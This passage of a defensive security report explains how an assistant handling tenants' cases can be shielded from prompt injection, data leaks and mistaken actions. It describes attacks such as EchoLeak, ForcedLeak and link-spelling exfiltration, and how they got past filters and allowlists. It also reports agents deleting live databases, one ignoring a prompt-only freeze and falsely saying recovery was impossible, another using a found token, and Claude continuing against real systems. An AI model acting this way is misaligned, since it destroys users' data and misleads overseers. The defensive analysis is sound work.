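In Progent, a model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with which inputs. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but the model can update them after reading tool results, so Progent is partly a model-written filter. The LaunchSafe researchers targeted this weakness with injections that presented the attacker's action as a routine step with prior approval, hoping the model would add it to the rules.

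They ran the test three times on part of AgentDojo, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. The table shows the averages, with task completion measured under the static attack.

| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
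| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent held up against the adaptive attack, but that attack was weak. It used one handwritten template and didn't revise the text after a failure, unlike the search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. It did worse on average than the static attack, probably because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The office tasks don't show whether Progent helps, since no attack worked there even without it. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. LaunchSafe builds security tools on this kind of defence, but its researchers state most of these limits themselves and don't claim to have settled the question.

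*AutoDojo* runs a stronger test, with an attacker that revises each injection over six rounds, seeing only how often the previous versions succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time without a defence, 28 per cent against the detector PIGuard, 7.7 per cent against Progent and never against CaMeL. Static attacks had never succeeded against PIGuard and had succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time against Progent, so adapting the attacks made them much more successful against PIGuard but no more successful against Progent's coded rules.

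Progent still blocked most attacks when requests were vague. When users left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 79 per cent of the time without a defence, 54 per cent with PIGuard and 8 per cent with Progent. The comparison covers only 24 cases, and part of Progent's protection comes from blocking the user's task too. For many such requests, its rules allow only tools that read data, so the agent can't complete the to-do list.

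These results favour rules in code over detectors, but the attacks ran for only six rounds. *The Attacker Moves Second* didn't test any defences that rely on rules in code, so nobody has yet attacked them on the scale used in that paper.

### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker may be able to do harm using only actions the agent is allowed to take. In one marketplace task designed by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the order record, which shows $899.99. The buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that adds $175 for repairs. If the agent accepts this policy, it will use the right tool and refund the right customer, but it will pay $1,074.99.

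Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection because the buyer has no authority to set the refund, even if the text reads as a claim and contains no instruction. Most researchers define prompt injection more narrowly, but the result matters under either definition. Across five models, such attacks succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time without a defence and 15.4 per cent with Progent. Progent's rules rarely helped because the task needed the refund tool and the agent had to find the amount while working. In a closer look at two of the models, Progent blocked 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents attempted.

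CaMeL did stop these attacks, but it also prevented most of the harmless tasks from being completed. The researchers suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. For the charity, code could take the deposit amount from the deposit scheme's record and ignore any figure in the landlord's letter. Someone would have to decide in advance which source has authority over each value. This is feasible for deposits but much harder for a request to write a helpful reply.

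Broad tools cause a similar problem. A coding agent may have a single tool that runs any command on a computer, so a rule that permits the tool permits almost everything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents of this kind and found that neither clearly reduced successful attacks. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. This result is still a reason to give an agent several narrow tools, such as one that adds a note to the open case file, instead of one that can run any database command.

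Limits on actions also don't prevent false content in the answer. The forum post could make the assistant tell a tenant that she has missed the deadline for challenging a deduction. No tool runs, so no policy applies, and she may give up money she could have recovered. CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent this kind of harm. The charity has to rely on choosing its sources and showing them beside the answer so that a caseworker can check it.

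### Approvals that nobody reads

When a task depends on untrusted text, some systems ask the user to approve the action. CaMeL can do this when a policy would otherwise refuse a legitimate call, such as the one using the address in the deposit scheme's letter. *Adaptive Evaluation* warns that the attacker can then try to deceive the user, and that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them.

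Suppose the assistant asks a caseworker for 40 approvals a day and one request in 10,000 results from an injection. Over 250 working days, she would see 10,000 requests, and on average one would be harmful. Few people would read the last request as carefully as the first.

The charity can reduce the number of approval requests by letting code approve routine cases, such as a reply to the tenant whose file is open, and asking a person only about new recipients or attachments from another case. If the model writes the request, an injection can make a disclosure sound routine. Ordinary code should therefore generate the request from the tool call, showing the full address, where it came from and the name of each attached file.

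## Can limits on outgoing data stop a leak?

An assistant can leak private data without sending a message, because every request for a web page sends the page's address to the server. Suppose an injection makes the charity's assistant request a page on the attacker's website, with a tenant's new street name added to the end of the web address. The attacker can then read the street name in the site's log, even if no such page exists. Approving every email by hand would not prevent this.

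### How reading becomes sending

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the user may never notice the request, because it can happen in the background while the software loads an image or previews a link. The table shows four such channels.

| Channel | What makes the request | Does the user have to click? | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page the assistant opens | The assistant's web tool | No | The site's owner |
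| Image in the answer | The user's browser or app | No | The owner of the site that hosts the image |
| Link in the answer | The user's browser | Yes | The owner of the linked site |
| Search query | The assistant's search tool | No | The search company, or a site whose own search box the tool uses |

When data leaks through an image or link, the model only writes text, and the user's browser makes the request. So data could still leak through a caseworker's browser even if the charity cut the assistant's server off from the internet.

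Anthropic's web fetch tool rejects URLs longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data each request can carry out. If the site's name takes up 50 of those characters, leaking a 5,000-character case file would take 25 requests, so a cap on requests limits how much can leak. Anthropic lets developers set a cap but doesn't set one by default. Even a cap of one request wouldn't protect a tenant who has left a violent partner, because her new home address fits in a single URL.

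Scanning outgoing addresses for private text can miss a secret that the model has encoded. The output check that Deep and colleagues tested has the same weakness.

### Taking links and images out of the answer

If the software shows answers as plain text, the browser has no image to load and the user has no link to click. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by not rendering links. Plain text doesn't prevent leaks through pages and searches that the assistant requests itself, and a user can still copy an address from the text and open it.

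Many products keep useful links and delete only external ones. This is riskier than deleting all links, because the program has to recognise every way of writing a link that the display software accepts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's email, files and chats, failed in this way in 2025. The flaw didn't require the user to click a link, unlike an earlier one that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July.

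### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the new flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak (official identifier CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how one email from outside a company could plant instructions that took effect when an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. The email got past four defences.

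| Defence | What it assumed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for injected text | An injection reads like an order to an AI system | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links and images | The program recognises every link format | Copilot also displayed a format that the program missed |
| Browser allowlist for images | Data sent to an allowed address stays there | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched any address it received |
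| Naming the sources of an answer | The user will see which email shaped the answer | The email told its recipient never to refer to it |

The browser allowlist was the last barrier. It had about 30 entries, mostly Microsoft domains, and would have blocked a request for an image on the attacker's server. But the researchers could make the browser request an image from Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server and passed on the data in the address. They had already found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

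Ravia says the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, which included the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. The attacker used the injection to request the most sensitive item. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

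Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions two reported changes. Copilot now strips embedded images and the link format its filter had missed from incoming outside content, and customers can keep outside messages out of Copilot in some situations. The second change is stronger because it separates untrusted text from private data, but it may also keep out an email the user needs. Neither change stops the Teams service from acting as a relay. To do that, Microsoft would have to prevent the service from fetching arbitrary addresses or remove it from the list of allowed domains.

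### Allowed addresses that strangers can use

An attacker may not need a relay if anyone can open an account at an allowed address. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an injection that made Claude save a user's last conversation to a file and upload it to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own file service. Anthropic's address was trusted, but anyone can register with Anthropic (mbgsec, *Claude Pirate*, 2025).

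The upload needed the attacker's account key, and Claude often refused the injected text because the key looked suspicious. mbgsec calls this refusal a soft boundary where a hard one was possible, since ordinary code can find keys by their pattern. For instance, a program could reject any upload that uses a key other than the user's own.

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, shows how an address can become unsafe after someone has approved it. Agentforce provides AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies use Web-to-Lead, a public form that adds enquiries to those records. The security company Noma found that an outsider could type instructions into the form and the agent would follow them when an employee asked about the enquiry. The injected instructions made the agent gather data from the customer records and put it in the address of an image.

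Salesforce had a browser allowlist to block such images, but the list included a domain that Salesforce had let expire. BeyondMachines reports that Noma's researchers bought the domain for $5. Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, says an expired domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control".

According to Information Security Buzz, any company using Web-to-Lead with Agentforce was at risk of leaking data, including contacts, sales plans and internal exchanges. Noma's evidence is a demonstration that sent data to its own server. The domain was for sale when Noma bought it, so no attacker was using this route then, though someone else may have owned the domain earlier.

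ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025 and the fix to 8 September. Salesforce took back the lapsed domain. It also told The Hacker News (2025) that the services behind Agentforce would enforce a list of trusted addresses for links that the agent calls or generates. This extends the check beyond images in the browser, but another lapsed domain on the list would allow the same leak again.

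### What an allowed address has to guarantee

Sending data to an allowed address is safe only if no outsider can read what arrives there, now or after the domain has a new owner. This test is stricter than the one for reading from a domain, which is that attackers can't write to its pages. As OpenAI points out, a reputable site can pass the reading test and still forward data to an outsider, for instance through a redirect.

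For each entry on its list, the charity would need to check whether the server forwards requests, whether strangers can open accounts there, and when the domain's registration expires. The charity's own document server should pass these checks, but the address of a large file-storage company would fail because an attacker can rent space there. Entries that cover every subdomain are also dangerous on services that give each customer a subdomain. Microsoft's list had such an entry for sharepoint.com, so the researchers could try a SharePoint site of their own.

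Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, recommends a domain allowlist only if nobody can use the listed domains to extract data, and he calls choosing such domains tricky. A person can check each entry properly if the assistant needs only five or six sites. OpenAI argues that a strict list for an assistant that browses freely would cause so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

### Addresses the model may not write

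Another control lets a tool open only URLs that are already in the conversation. A program enforces this limit on Anthropic's web fetch tool, so an injection can't make Claude add a tenant's street name to a URL and open it.

Anthropic still warns of "residual risk". It advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. If leaks are a concern, it suggests turning the tool off, limiting the number of requests or allowing only known safe domains.

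*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, July 2026) describes an attack by Ayush Paul, who noticed that Claude could open links on any page it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out facts about the user by following one link after another. Claude never wrote an address, but the order in which it opened the links revealed the data. In the demonstration, Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude could access through its memory of past chats.

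The rule assumed that an address written by somebody else can't contain the user's data. That is true of a single address, but choosing one address from a set also conveys information:

information in bits = *n* × log₂ *k*

Here *n* is the number of requests and *k* is the number of links to choose from each time. With 26 links, one for each letter, each request conveys about 4.7 bits, so ten requests convey about 47 bits and can spell any ten-letter name. Two links and one request are enough to reveal whether a tenant has a disability.

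Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped web fetch from following links inside pages it has fetched. This makes the tool less useful. The charity's assistant could open a council's index page but not follow the link there to the guide on deposits, unless a search also returned the guide or the tenant supplied the guide's address.

The fetch tool probably still permits some addresses that come from strangers. Willison pointed out in 2025 that developers often paste untrusted text, such as an incoming email, into the part of the prompt that holds the user's message. The tool then treats every link in the email as one the user supplied. An attacker could also try to get several pages into the search results and learn something from seeing which one Claude opens, though that would be slower and less reliable than Paul's method.

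### OpenAI's check against public addresses

OpenAI's ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. The crawler would almost certainly not have recorded an address with a tenant's street name added to it. In that case, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may share information from the conversation.

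Unlike a domain list, this rule lets the assistant read a little-known site while blocking a made-up address on a famous one. OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data. The same calculation applies as in Paul's attack, because an attacker can publish many ordinary pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and see which ones ChatGPT opens. OpenAI's post reports no test results, so it's hard to say how much could leak this way.

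OpenAI applies the check to searches in Deep Research, its tool for writing long reports, as well as to web pages. If a search would pass on information from the conversation, OpenAI either blocks it or shows the user what it would send. Few other controls address leaks through searches.

Many harmless links will fail the test. OpenAI's help pages give the example of a link to a car search that includes the user's home city, London. The link is useful because it contains personal information, and no program can tell from the address alone whether the user wants to share it. OpenAI also asks users to confirm every link to a site that has told the company not to catalogue it.

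### Reading from stored copies

The strongest control on browsing is to make no live requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits web browsing to cached pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It would stop an attack like Paul's, because the attacker's server would receive no request showing which page the assistant read.

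Not every cache gives this protection. Anthropic's fetch tool caches pages for speed, and presumably contacts the live site when it has no recent copy.

Lockdown Mode also turns off image retrieval, Deep Research, file downloads and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. Search results may be stale or missing when the setting is on, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, doesn't list clickable links among the features the setting removes, so the link warnings still matter. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

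An injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still change the answer or use any connected app that remains available, such as a calendar or a shared drive. In an organisation's managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't turn every app off, and administrators have to choose which actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to judge an action that changes something by who can see the result. If the charity's assistant adds a note to an internal case file, only staff can read it, but adding the same note to a repairs calendar shared with landlords gives them the tenant's data without a web request.

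## Do the same limits help when an instruction is mistaken?

The charity's assistant can delete the wrong file or write to the wrong address even when nobody is attacking it. Limits on what it can access and do still reduce the harm, because they apply whatever the reason for a request. The table gives an invented example of each kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| The user asks for the wrong thing | A caseworker orders the deletion of a closed case but picks the wrong one of two tenants with the same name |
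| The operator configures the system wrongly | An administrator connects a trial version of the assistant to the live case files |
| The model misreads a sound instruction | Asked to remove duplicate letters, the assistant deletes the originals too |
| A retrieved document is honestly wrong or outdated | The assistant sends a tenancy agreement to an address that the deposit scheme gave up last year |

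An injection detector would flag none of the four, because none involves an injection. Checking each action against the user's request, as RETA does, might save the original letters. It wouldn't save the wrong tenant's case, because the caseworker did ask for that deletion. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, in which every user instruction is harmless and the harm becomes apparent only while the agent is working. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a model to search for such failures by proposing damage that an agent could plausibly do during an ordinary task.

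A database that accepts no delete commands from the assistant would keep both the letters and the wrong tenant's case. Least privilege therefore protects against errors as well as attacks. It can't correct the deposit scheme's old address, but a rule that allows email only to addresses in the charity's address book would stop the email if staff had kept the book up to date.

### Three deleted databases

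In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze existed only in the prompt. When the agent's queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands. These affected real data because Replit used one database for both development and the published app, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

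The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Replit now connects the agent to a development database and gives the published app a separate one. Replit's *Data recovery* lists a way to restore each database, so users don't have to rely on the agent to tell them what is recoverable. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubts that this is a real freeze. A read-only login would enforce a freeze, at least on the data.

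In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding program Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the incident as described by Railway, the company that hosted the database. Nobody had told the agent to delete the database. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command. The token covered the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment.

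On Railway's website, users could undo a deletion for 48 hours. The agent used Railway's programming interface instead, where deletion was immediate and the backups seemed to vanish too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the model less than he blamed the lack of a confirmation step and where Railway kept the backups. Railway recovered all the data, and on 1 May Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now also covered the programming interface.

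Abdelwahab adds that Railway's newer connection for agents has a fixed set of tools, so an agent can't "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing.

Asking a person to confirm a command fails if they can't see what it will affect. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the developer alexeyondata describes a deletion in February 2026 that he could have stopped. He was using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud services and records what exists in a file. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing services as missing and began creating duplicates.

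While the agent was removing the duplicates, the user copied his old files over. The agent replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the live services of an online course platform. It then proposed destroying everything listed in it. The user thought that meant only the duplicates, so he let the agent go ahead. The command deleted two and a half years of coursework and every backup he could see. Amazon, his cloud provider, found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

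The agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. A confirmation request naming the course database, which had 1.9 million rows in one table alone, would probably have stopped him.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an operator's mistake. In these tests, Claude had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, Claude reached the internet and gained access to real systems belonging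 to three organisations. In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real website.

The earliest incidents date from April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran. It also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. A clearer prompt could plausibly have prevented a misunderstanding, but only closing the connection would have guaranteed that Claude stayed offline.

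Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its own evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and carried on, while a newer research model stopped when it recognised this.

The next table compares four limits across these cases. The entries on what a limit would have changed are inferences from the published accounts.

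| Case | Read-only access | Separate test environment | Reversible action | Confirmation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Would have prevented the deletion | Missing; would have protected the live data | Held, despite the agent's report | Would probably have stopped it, given the freeze |
| PocketOS | Would have prevented the deletion | Existed, but the token also covered live data | Missing; would have shortened the outage | Missing; might have stopped it |
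| Course platform | Would have prevented the deletion | Missing; would have protected the platform | Failed; the visible backups went too | The owner saw the command and let it run |
| Anthropic's tests | Unsuitable, since the task was to break in | Failed; it was open to the internet | Can't undo the copying of data | Might have exposed the first outside connection |

### Mistakes in the limit itself

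A mistake in the retrieval scope can be just as hard to notice as Anthropic's open connection, which produced no error message. If a blocklist entry is misspelt, the system can still reach the forum it was meant to block, and if a guide has the wrong country label, the tenants who need it won't see it.

Staff might set a date limit of 30 April 2026 to check how the assistant handles an old dispute, then forget to remove it. The assistant would then miss every later change in the law, but its searches would look normal in the logs because the software would be following its settings.

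The most direct way to check a limit is to try something it should block. One attempt to open an outside page from Anthropic's test machines would probably have revealed the connection. Reading a sample of records is much less reliable. If Anthropic had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 4 per cent.

The charity could run a few test questions every night, each with one page the search must return and one it must not. A question about the newest law would reveal a forgotten cutoff the next morning.

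### What models do when the answer isn't there

When the scope excludes the page a tenant needs, the assistant may answer without it. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that when the retrieved text was insufficient, all the models it tested often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. They also declined less often with retrieval than without it.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested a situation close to the forgotten cutoff. The study gave 27 models access to a 31 March 2025 copy of a wiki about the video game Minecraft, then asked them 300 questions about features documented later. On average, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer 17.1 per cent of the time without retrieval and 56.4 per cent with one search. When they could request up to two more rounds of searching, the figure fell to 46.4 per cent. The extra rounds raised accuracy on 700 answerable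 questions only from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent.

The two studies disagree about whether retrieval makes models more willing to decline, perhaps because they used different kinds of questions. *Sufficient Context* used answerable questions, so a model might have answered from its training data, correctly or not. The other study asked about new Minecraft features that were meant to be absent from every model's training data, and a retrieved list of older items may have made it easier to detect that they were missing.

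Some models denied that the new feature existed. When asked how much protection copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B said that the item didn't exist and so would provide none. The correct answer is four points. An assistant with an old training cutoff could make the same error about a tenant's new legal right. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at acknowledging the gap in their knowledge.

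Training a model to decline more often can also make it decline questions it could answer. After such training, one small model acknowledged the gap in 89.3 per cent of cases, up from 35.7 per cent, but attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) likewise found that some smaller models tended to decline even when the retrieved text was sufficient.

A simple instruction may work better. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of three-part questions, including questions about UK immigration. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 per cent of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90 per cent. These rates fell to 0 and 6 per cent when Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something. A rule in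 the prompt can work well here because no attacker is trying to override it.

The remaining errors were subtler. For example, a model might state that the required English test score was 6.5 when the material said that only most programmes require it. A stronger model acting as judge found added or exaggerated claims in 17 to 19 per cent of the covered parts, even with the instruction. Mohammadi wrote all 30 cases in this pilot, so the size of the improvement matters more than the exact rates.

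Telling a model to decline is much less effective when a document is wrong than when evidence is missing. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models told to decline if the retrieved text was insufficient. They answered at most 3 per cent of questions when the evidence was missing. When one passage contained a plausible false answer, they answered 41.6 per cent, and 63 per cent of those answers repeated the false one. Comparing each answer with what the model gave from memory cut the rate to 13.3 per cent, but it also discarded many correct answers. Larger models may do better, but a model has little other evidence to use if the only relevant passage is wrong.

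### Showing what the assistant searched

The charity can make some scope errors visible by printing the scope beside every answer, for example "Searched: our advice library, Scotland, law in force on 12 June 2026". Ordinary code should write this line from the filters it applied, because a model could describe them wrongly. A tenant asking about a flat in Carlisle could see that the assistant had searched Scottish law instead of English law, and a caseworker in June could see that the search had used a cutoff date in April.

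If the sources don't contain the answer, the assistant should say that it found nothing in those sources, not that no such rule exists. On the horse armour question, Gemma 4 31B correctly responded that the retrieved text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions and did not contain the answer. If the sources cover only part of a question, the assistant should answer that part and name what is missing.

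Code can produce the message when a search returns no results, but this rarely happens with similarity searches. For 71.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft*, the results included a passage that covered the situation in the question but not the missing fact. The charity would need a minimum similarity score, an instruction like Mohammadi's, or both. The message can also offer a wider search, as long as the user, not the model, chooses whether to run it.

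Users may ignore the scope line, and none of these experiments tested whether they read it. The line also can't reveal a wrong label. If an English guide is mislabelled "Scotland", the line will correctly show that the assistant searched Scottish sources, so the answer also needs to show the guide's title and publisher.
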